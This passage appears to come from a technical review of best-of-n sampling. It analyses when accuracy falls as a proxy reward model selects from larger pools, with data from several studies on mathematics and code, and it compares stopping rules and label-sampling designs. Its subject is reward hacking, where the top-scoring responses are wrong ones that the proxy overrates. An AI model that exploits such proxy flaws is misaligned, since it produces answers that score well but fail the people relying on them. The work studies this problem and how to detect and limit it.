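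The paper found that gold scores departed from a Gaussian on four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22 (a Gaussian has zero skewness). The best responses to these prompts are therefore closer to the average than they would be under a Gaussian with the same spread. This should make the gain from large pools smaller than ρσ_R·m(n), but it still can't cause a decline if the errors are independent and Gaussian.

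In all of these experiments, a "fall in true reward" is a disagreement between two reward models, and the gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. If both models overrate long or confident answers, the gold score keeps rising where human approval might not, and the experiment misses the decline. The gold model may also underrate unusual responses that people would like, so the experiment could show a decline where human approval doesn't fall. The proxies also learned from the gold model's labels, which probably makes them better proxies for it than for people.

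### Do wrong answers have the wider spread of scores?

In the Gaussian theory, the warning sign for answers that a program can check is that correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more.

Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in a public dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a base policy. The problems cover school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. Six recent reward models from the top of a leaderboard, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, scored the responses.

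For three combinations of dataset and base policy, the paper lists the mean and variance of each reward model's scores. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions involve the 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on competition mathematics.

These figures describe whole datasets, whereas best-of-n compares answers to one problem. Yano and colleagues also counted individual problems, and their counts sort into the four Gaussian phases as follows:

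| Higher average score | Wider spread | Share of problems | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | 70.8% | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Correct answers | Correct answers | 18.1% | Rises towards 1 |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | 9.7% | Falls towards 0 |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | 1.4% | Falls, then rises towards 1 |

If scores were Gaussian, accuracy would eventually fall to zero on about four problems in five. Yano and colleagues take the pattern as possible evidence that reward hacking is frequent in practice. The skew of the scores, also listed in their table, gives a reason to doubt this. In 12 of the 18 cases, the wrong answers' scores have a shorter upper tail than lower tail, so much of their extra variance comes from very low scores. Best-of-n never selects those low-scoring answers, so they don't make it riskier.

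The fit tests reported for the reward model RAMO on competition mathematics are consistent with this. A Gaussian passed for 47% of the score distributions of correct answers. Allowing heavier tails raised this only to 53%, allowing asymmetry raised it to 74%, and allowing both raised it to 81%. At least for this reward model, the main departure from the Gaussian is asymmetry, so the variance alone is a poor guide to which group has the highest scores.

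### Where accuracy fell in pools of 10,000

Yano and colleagues also measured accuracy directly, by repeatedly drawing n of the 10,000 responses at random. For the four reward models with full results, accuracy across all problems rose at every doubling from 32 draws to 8,192. The gains were small. The best of the four, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, rose from 33.5% to 39.5% over this 256-fold increase in draws. Average accuracy therefore did not show the decline that the Gaussian classification predicts for most problems, although a decline could still start beyond 8,192 draws.

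On the problems where reward hacking occurred, which the paper reports separately, accuracy fell steeply as the number of draws grew. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, accuracy peaked at 256 draws and was down to 3.7% by 8,192. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy fell from the smallest pool shown onward, from 19.0% at 32 draws to 5.7% at 8,192. Reward hacking occurred on particularly many problems with RAMO.

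The steepness is partly a result of how the experiment works. Suppose that the top-scoring response among a problem's 10,000 is wrong. Any sample that includes it fails, and a sample of n omits it with probability 1 − n/10,000. Dividing the measured accuracy by this probability gives the success rate among samples that omit the top response. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the results are:

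| n | Accuracy, all problems | Accuracy, hacked problems | Chance of omitting the top response | Implied success rate when it is omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.351 | 0.163 | 0.974 | 0.167 |
| 1,024 | 0.361 | 0.151 | 0.898 | 0.168 |
| 4,096 | 0.371 | 0.103 | 0.590 | 0.175 |
| 8,192 | 0.373 | 0.037 | 0.181 | 0.202 |

The last column hardly changes, so a single wrong response per problem could account for nearly the whole fall. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and the Allen Institute model show much the same pattern up to 4,096 draws. The 4-billion-parameter Skywork model differs, with accuracy on these problems still at 17.9% after 8,192 draws.

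These single responses might be real traps of the kind the theory predicts will appear once in a pool of about 10,000. But chance would produce the same table. If a proxy's accuracy were 17% at every n, the top response would be wrong in most pools, and selecting only those pools would give a curve that falls to zero at 10,000 draws. The hacked problems are the ones where accuracy fell, so the data can't separate the two explanations. A second pool of 10,000 responses to the same problems would separate them, because only real traps would lower accuracy again.

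### Mathematics answers scored without the question

Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored the answers: three from the Skywork series and the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model. When the reward models saw the question along with the answer, none of the eight curves, one for each reward model and dataset, fell by a statistically clear amount. Seven peaked before 256 draws, but then fell by at most 0.007, well within the noise.

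Flat curves like these fit several of the theory's cases. Errors with Laplace tails would produce a plateau, Gaussian errors would produce a rise too slow to see, and rare traps would produce a decline that starts at a larger n. Cobbe and colleagues saw a decline on GSM8K only past 400 solutions, so a pool of 256 could easily be too small to show one.

Gui and colleagues then gave the reward models the answers without the questions. One of the eight new curves, Tulu-3's on MATH-500, fell clearly. To find out why, they tried one version that replaced the question with the words "[Question omitted]" and another that paired each answer with a different problem's question.

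| What Tulu-3 saw | Rank accuracy | Accuracy of the top 1%, relative to average | Peak n | Drop from the peak to 256 draws (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 (−0.012 to 0.022) |
| Answer alone | 0.581 | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 (0.032 to 0.088) |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 0.698 | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 (−0.007 to 0.023) |
| Wrong question and answer | 0.613 | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 (−0.014 to 0.034) |

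Tulu-3 had no question in the third row either, and its curve stayed flat, so missing information doesn't explain the fall. The answer-alone version also changed the format. A reward model normally reads a user's question followed by an assistant's reply, but this version gave it the answer as the user's message. Gui and colleagues call this an important confound and leave the cause open.

Low rank accuracy doesn't explain the fall either. On GSM8K, Tulu-3's rank accuracy was even lower when it was given the answer alone (0.569), but the drop there was only 0.002.

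The top-scoring answers in the failing case were shorter than the rest, had fewer equation signs and were less likely to put the final answer in a box. The experimenters graded answers by extracting the boxed result and checking for an exact match, so a correct answer without a box may have counted as wrong. Answers in the top 1% were 2.6 percentage points less likely to have a box than the rest, and their accuracy was 3.1 points below average. Part of the measured drop in accuracy could therefore come from the grading.

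### Why the clearest failures were in code

The broadest test in the same paper reuses a public collection of scored responses from 2024. It has 32 responses to each prompt, from four base policies, on five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge questions, following instructions about format, and the short Python problems of MBPP+. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on each task, giving 65 combinations. For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four top-scoring responses in a pool of 32 with the accuracy of the whole pool.

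The top four were worse than average in six combinations, all on MBPP+:

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Accuracy of the top four, relative to average | Peak n | Drop from the peak to 32 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
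| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Four of these results, for Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, appeared earlier as examples of a curve that peaks and curves that only fall. The evidence for the other two is weaker because their losses were not statistically significant after correcting for the many combinations tested.

The table fits well with the rule that a second draw helps only if a random correct answer usually outscores a random wrong one. The two models with rank accuracy above one half peak at 2 draws, and the four below it peak at 1. The rule is an identity for a single prompt, so the agreement is partly guaranteed, but the rule could have failed for an average over about 500 prompts.

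The theory gives most reason to worry about a proxy with 99.9% rank accuracy and a few rare traps, which looks excellent until the pool is large. The six models in the table were instead bad at ranking programs in general, and an ordinary test would have caught them. Gui and colleagues compared three ways of predicting where a limit on n would improve accuracy on fresh prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the accuracy of the top-scoring responses reached 0.983 and those based on plain rank accuracy reached 0.972, a difference well within the noise. Predictions based on the spread of the raw scores reached 0.355, worse than chance. That fits the theory, since the shape of the score distribution doesn't determine V(n).

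The wrong programs at the top were mostly polished. Compared with other wrong programs, they were about 13% longer and had three more lines. They were slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the function that the task asked for and to describe it in a comment at its start. They were also less likely to include repeated examples or tests. This matches the starting assumption of the theory of unequal spreads, that the reward model scores a few wrong answers above most correct ones. These are only correlations, because nobody tested whether changing the programs' style changed their scores.

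The averages in the table hide large differences between base policies. With Eurus, the top four programs were 13.0 percentage points better than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them and 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. On the Haiku programs, accuracy dropped by 0.178 between the peak and 32 draws, three times the figure in the table. The other five failing reward models also did well with some base policies and badly with others. An accuracy curve therefore describes one pairing of reward model and base policy, and a reward model that passes with one base policy may fail with another.

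The 59 combinations without a bad upper tail are weaker evidence than the six with one, because a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of ranks can change V(32) by at most 0.032. That is smaller than the uncertainty in most of these estimates. The interval for the Eurus drop, for example, ran from 0.018 to 0.100. A fall like the one past 400 solutions in the 2021 experiment would not be visible in a pool of 32. The reward models and base policies are from 2024 or earlier, so the share of combinations that fail may be quite different for newer ones.

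## Can the best n be found before true reward starts to fall?

A reward model that fails with one base policy may work with another, so the best n has to be found from measurements on the specific pair of reward model and base policy. A single pool of K responses per prompt, labelled with true reward, gives an estimate of V(n) for every n up to K. The simplest method is to pick the n with the highest estimate.

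### Solving for the peak

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, solves an equation for the peak instead of comparing pool sizes. It needs true rewards only once, to set n, so they can come from a stronger reward model or a language-model judge that would be too expensive to run on every response. The algorithm converts proxy scores to ranks, treats n as continuous and looks for the value at which the slope of V(n) is zero:

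∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The weights on Q are negative below rank e^(−1/n) and positive above it, and the two sides have the same total size. The equation therefore holds when the weighted average of Q is the same on both sides of that rank. In the trap example, the solution is n = 44.25, which rounds to the true peak at n = 44.

A zero slope can also mark a trough, as it does at 12 draws in the cubic example. Khalaf and colleagues suggest solving the equation with standard methods such as bisection, which narrows an interval whose ends have slopes of opposite sign. If bisection starts with the interval from 5 to 100 draws, it returns 12, the worst number of draws. Computing the estimate of V(n) at every n avoids this. For a pool of 12,600, the size in their experiments, that takes about 80 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

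HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks a response from the pool at random, with odds that grow exponentially with its score. A setting λ controls how strongly the score counts. At λ = 0 every response has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. At the best λ, true reward and proxy rank are uncorrelated among the responses the method returns. When Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy for just the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-n reached about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 draws.

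### Stopping at the first step without a gain

For a single-peaked Q, Gui and colleagues recommend stopping at the first extra draw that brings no gain. With a labelled pool of K responses, sorted by score, the estimated gain from one more draw is

V̂(n+1) − V̂(n) = Σⱼ wₙ(j) · (rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ), where wₙ(j) = C(j, n)(K − j) / [C(K, n)(K − n)].

The weight wₙ(j) is the probability that n draws from the pool all rank j or lower and that the next one ranks higher.

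The rule is exact for the true curve, but sampling noise can easily produce a step without a gain before the real peak. The tests with Tulu-3 on competition mathematics show how uncertain the location can be. Gui and colleagues also estimated the peak after smoothing the calibration curve in several ways:

| What Tulu-3 saw | Peak n without smoothing | Range across smoothing methods |
|---|---|---|
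| Question and answer | 68 | 6 to 45 |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 82 | 6 to 59 |
| Wrong question and answer | 18 | 5 to 25 |
| Answer alone | 3 | 3 to 4 |

Only the last curve had a statistically clear fall, and only its peak stayed in the same place. The other curves are so flat near the top that small fluctuations determine where the maximum is.

True reward also changes little near its peak, so a small error in pool size has little effect. In the trap example, any pool size from 30 to 60 gives a true reward within 0.02 of the peak. Errors of a factor of ten or more are the ones to avoid, and a rough estimate can usually rule them out within the range of pool sizes tested.

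Picking the n with the highest estimate is itself selection by a noisy score, so the estimate at the chosen n tends to be too high. Choosing n on half of the prompts and measuring its benefit on the other half removes this bias.

### A warning from the top ranks

Gui and colleagues built such a split into a test that first checks whether n needs a limit. Their statistic averages Q(u) − μ over the top ranks. If it is negative, the highest-scoring responses are, on average, worse than a random draw.

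They applied it to the 65 combinations of reward model and task with 32 responses per prompt. For each, they split the prompts in half. If the top four responses by score were worse than average in one half, they used that half to choose a cap on n from eight values between 1 and 32. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half and repeated this with the halves swapped.

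Of the 130 resulting tests, only nine had a cap that clearly helped on the fresh prompts. The statistic predicted these only slightly better than plain rank accuracy did (0.983 versus 0.972, as reported earlier). Average precision, a stricter measure for rare events, was 0.825 for the statistic, 0.747 for rank accuracy and 0.069 for guessing, but the difference between the statistic and rank accuracy wasn't significant here either.

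Compared with always using 32 draws, the procedure raised accuracy by an average of 0.0085 over all 65 combinations and 0.092 over the six with a bad upper tail. Those six account for the whole benefit, since 6 × 0.092 / 65 ≈ 0.0085. Soft best-of-n applied to ranks, with its λ chosen on the same half of the prompts, gained 0.0068 over all combinations and 0.092 over the six, so the cap did about as well.

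The test is easier than it looks because all six reward models ranked poorly overall, and for four of them the right decision was not to use the reward model at all. The data therefore didn't include the rare-trap case, where a statistic about the top ranks should be most useful.

The trigger can also miss a decline. In the earlier Gaussian example where wrong answers have the wider spread, V(n) peaks at 0.44 with 6 draws and falls to about 0.36 by 32. But about 43% of the answers in the top eighth by score are right, compared with 30% overall, so the statistic is positive and the procedure leaves n at 32, losing about a fifth of the peak accuracy. In the trap example, the statistic for the top eighth is +0.7. It turns negative only for a band close to the top 0.1%, and measuring that band takes pools of about a thousand responses. A negative value is good evidence of a problem at pool sizes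 that reach the band, but a positive value doesn't show that n is below the peak. When labels for a whole pool exist, the estimated curve V̂(n) is the better guide.

### Which responses to label

Labelling the whole pool is often too expensive, and most of the labels would be wasted because a response of median rank is almost never selected from a large pool. *The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) works out how to choose which responses to label so that one set of labels serves every pool size up to some N. The chance of labelling a response at rank u should be proportional to the largest weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ that any of those pool sizes gives it. Each label is then weighted in inverse proportion to that chance.

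With N = 100 and 500 labels, the standard error of the estimate is at most 0.037 at every n up to 100. It can reach 0.16 if the labels are spread evenly over the ranks. Fitas tested the design on programs that two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, wrote for 82 coding problems. The proxy score was the share of automatically generated tests a program passed, and a separate set of tests supplied the true reward. In 95% of 2,000 repetitions, the largest error anywhere on the curve stayed below 0.060 for the smaller model, compared with 0.143 for even labelling. For the larger model, the figures were 0.048 and 0.079.

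All this gives the best n for an average prompt, but individual prompts can differ widely. In the same paper, Fitas scored each solution to 127 school mathematics problems by how common its final answer was in a separate set of 2,000 solutions. For the smaller model, accuracy rose from 76.8% at one draw to 88.2% at 4,096. On 14 of the problems it fell by more than one percentage point, and on the worst by 48 points. Those problems needed a smaller n, but a new prompt comes without the labels needed to identify it as one of them.

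### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the scores for the current prompt. As responses arrive, a program fits a mixture of two Gaussians to their scores. It treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the lower component has the wider spread, the program calculates n* from the fitted means and spreads using the crossover formula. It stops once it has drawn at least 32 responses and at least n*.

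They tried this on their pools of 10,000 responses, with a planned limit of 8,192 draws. The problems labeled "hacked" below are those where accuracy fell as n grew.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, with the rule | Hacked problems, no stopping | Hacked problems, with the rule | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
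| Skywork 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

On the hacked problems, the rule recovered between a quarter and a half of the accuracy lost by drawing past the best pool size. It recovered no more partly because n* marks the point where wrong answers catch up, which can come long after V(n) has peaked. The gain is also partly a selection effect, because any rule that stops early would look good on problems chosen for their falling accuracy. Over all problems, accuracy barely changed except with the Allen Institute model, and the main benefit was fewer draws. Cutting the pool by 28% on every problem would also have lowered accuracy only slightly. For the smallest Skywork model, the loss would have been about 0.1 percentage points, estimated by interpolating between the measured pool sizes.

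The rule depends on the correct answers having the higher mean. When the wrong answers have the higher mean, they usually also have the wider spread, so the rule never stops and does no harm. On the 1.4% of problems where they have the narrower spread, the rule may stop just before accuracy recovers. Requiring the two means to differ by at least one point reduces this share to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of problems where stopping can help from 70.8% to 57.2%.

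### Reading the tail of the scores

A different approach keeps the pool size and changes how boldly the program selects from it. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the shape of the score distribution separately for each prompt. They rescale the proxy scores to run from 0 to 1 and assume that the share of responses within a distance x of the maximum is roughly

x^(1/κ).

When κ = 2, a tenth of the responses score within 0.01 of the maximum, but when κ = 0.5, only one in 10,000 does. The method estimates κ with the Hill estimator, a standard measure of tails. Here the estimator takes the responses within a cutoff distance of the maximum, divides the cutoff by each response's distance, and averages the logarithms of the results. If κ is small, the method selects almost as aggressively as best-of-n. As κ grows, it moves towards a more cautious rule, in which a response's odds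 of being selected grow only in proportion to its score.

Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a "heavy tail", which is easy to confuse with the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier. They mean that proxy scores, rather than proxy errors, crowd near an upper limit. A score with an upper limit can't have a heavy tail in the earlier sense. The two senses can even imply opposite levels of caution. The trap example has a light tail by their definition, because only one response in a thousand is near the maximum score, so the method would select boldly even though bold selection fails there. On an easy prompt where a good reward model gives most answers a nearly perfect score, the tail is heavy and the method becomes needlessly cautious.

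Their argument for caution comes from an upper bound on regret that multiplies the penalty for moving away from the base policy by the proxy's root-mean-square error. That error is a separate term in the bound, and κ carries no information about it. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests, for several combinations of base policy and reward model. The improvement may well be real, but it would mean that the shape of those models' scores happens to correlate with how reliable they are, which has to be checked again for each new reward model.

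### Why the scores alone can't settle it

Any curve Q with values between 0 and 1 can be the calibration curve for any set of proxy scores without ties, because making each response at rank u right with probability Q(u) leaves the scores unchanged. The same scores are therefore compatible with every shape of V(n) that such a curve can produce.

In the Gaussian example, scores come from a narrow group of right answers and a wide group of wrong ones. Swapping the labels, so that the wide group contains the right answers, changes neither the scores nor which answer wins each pool, but it turns every success into a failure and every failure into a success.

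| n | V(n), original labels | V(n), labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 6 | 0.440 | 0.560 |
| 100 | 0.265 | 0.735 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.905 |

A pool of six draws is best in one column and worst in the other. Under the two-Gaussian rule, sampling would stop at 32 draws or soon after in both cases.

Assuming that the error is independent of quality doesn't help either. If R is Gaussian and ε follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, V(n) eventually returns to μ. Swapping the two distributions makes V(n) rise without limit, even though the sum S = R + ε has the same distribution in both cases.

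This is why Gui and colleagues did no better than chance when they used the spread of the scores to predict where a cap would help. They couldn't test Best-of-Tails itself because the public scores had no common upper limit.

A few labels on the highest-scoring answers are more useful than any number of extra scores. In the example above, if we label the ten highest-scoring answers out of 1,000, about two will be right under the original labels and about eight under the swapped ones.

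### What a pool of K responses can't show

The invisible-tails lemma implies that a pool of K responses, even a labeled one, can't rule out a decline in true reward for n above K. Gui and colleagues therefore advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond K.

Fitas calculated how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose someone knows V(n) exactly for every n from 1 to m, for answers that are right or wrong. The possible values of V(N) at a larger N can still span a range as wide as

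1 + 2·Σᵣ (−1)ʳ · cos²ᴺ(rπ / (2(m + 1))), with r running from 1 to m.

The range is widest when V(n) is 0.5 at all the known sizes. With m = 32 and N = 1,000, the formula gives a width of 0.79, so accuracy at 1,000 draws could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Testing more prompts with 32 responses each makes the averages for n up to 32 more precise but doesn't narrow this range.

Averages from real data are also compatible with very different results at larger n. For the smaller model in the coding data, Fitas took the measured accuracy at 1 to 8 draws and looked for calibration curves that reproduce it. Some gave an accuracy of 18.6% at 100 draws and others 99.2%, while the measured value was 71.5%. The extreme curves are contrived, and Fitas doesn't suggest that they are typical, but the averages up to 8 draws don't rule them out.

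The formula depends mainly on the ratio m²/N, so exact values up to 100 draws would determine V(1,000) almost perfectly. But measured values are never exact, and Fitas proves that the number of sampled responses must grow in proportion to N to keep the same precision, even if every label is free and the exact rank of each response is known. A flaw in the top 1/N of ranks strongly affects best-of-N, and a sample much smaller than N will probably contain no response from those ranks.

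The number of labels, by contrast, needs to grow only like log N. One way to achieve this is to draw N responses to a prompt one at a time and label a response only if it scores higher than all earlier ones. The i-th draw does so with probability 1/i, so a run of 1,000 draws needs about 7.5 labels on average. Those labels give the true reward of the top-scoring response at every pool size from 1 to 1,000. One run for each of 400 prompts takes 400,000 scored responses but only about 3,000 labels. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of V(n) is then at most 0.025 at every n up to 1,000.
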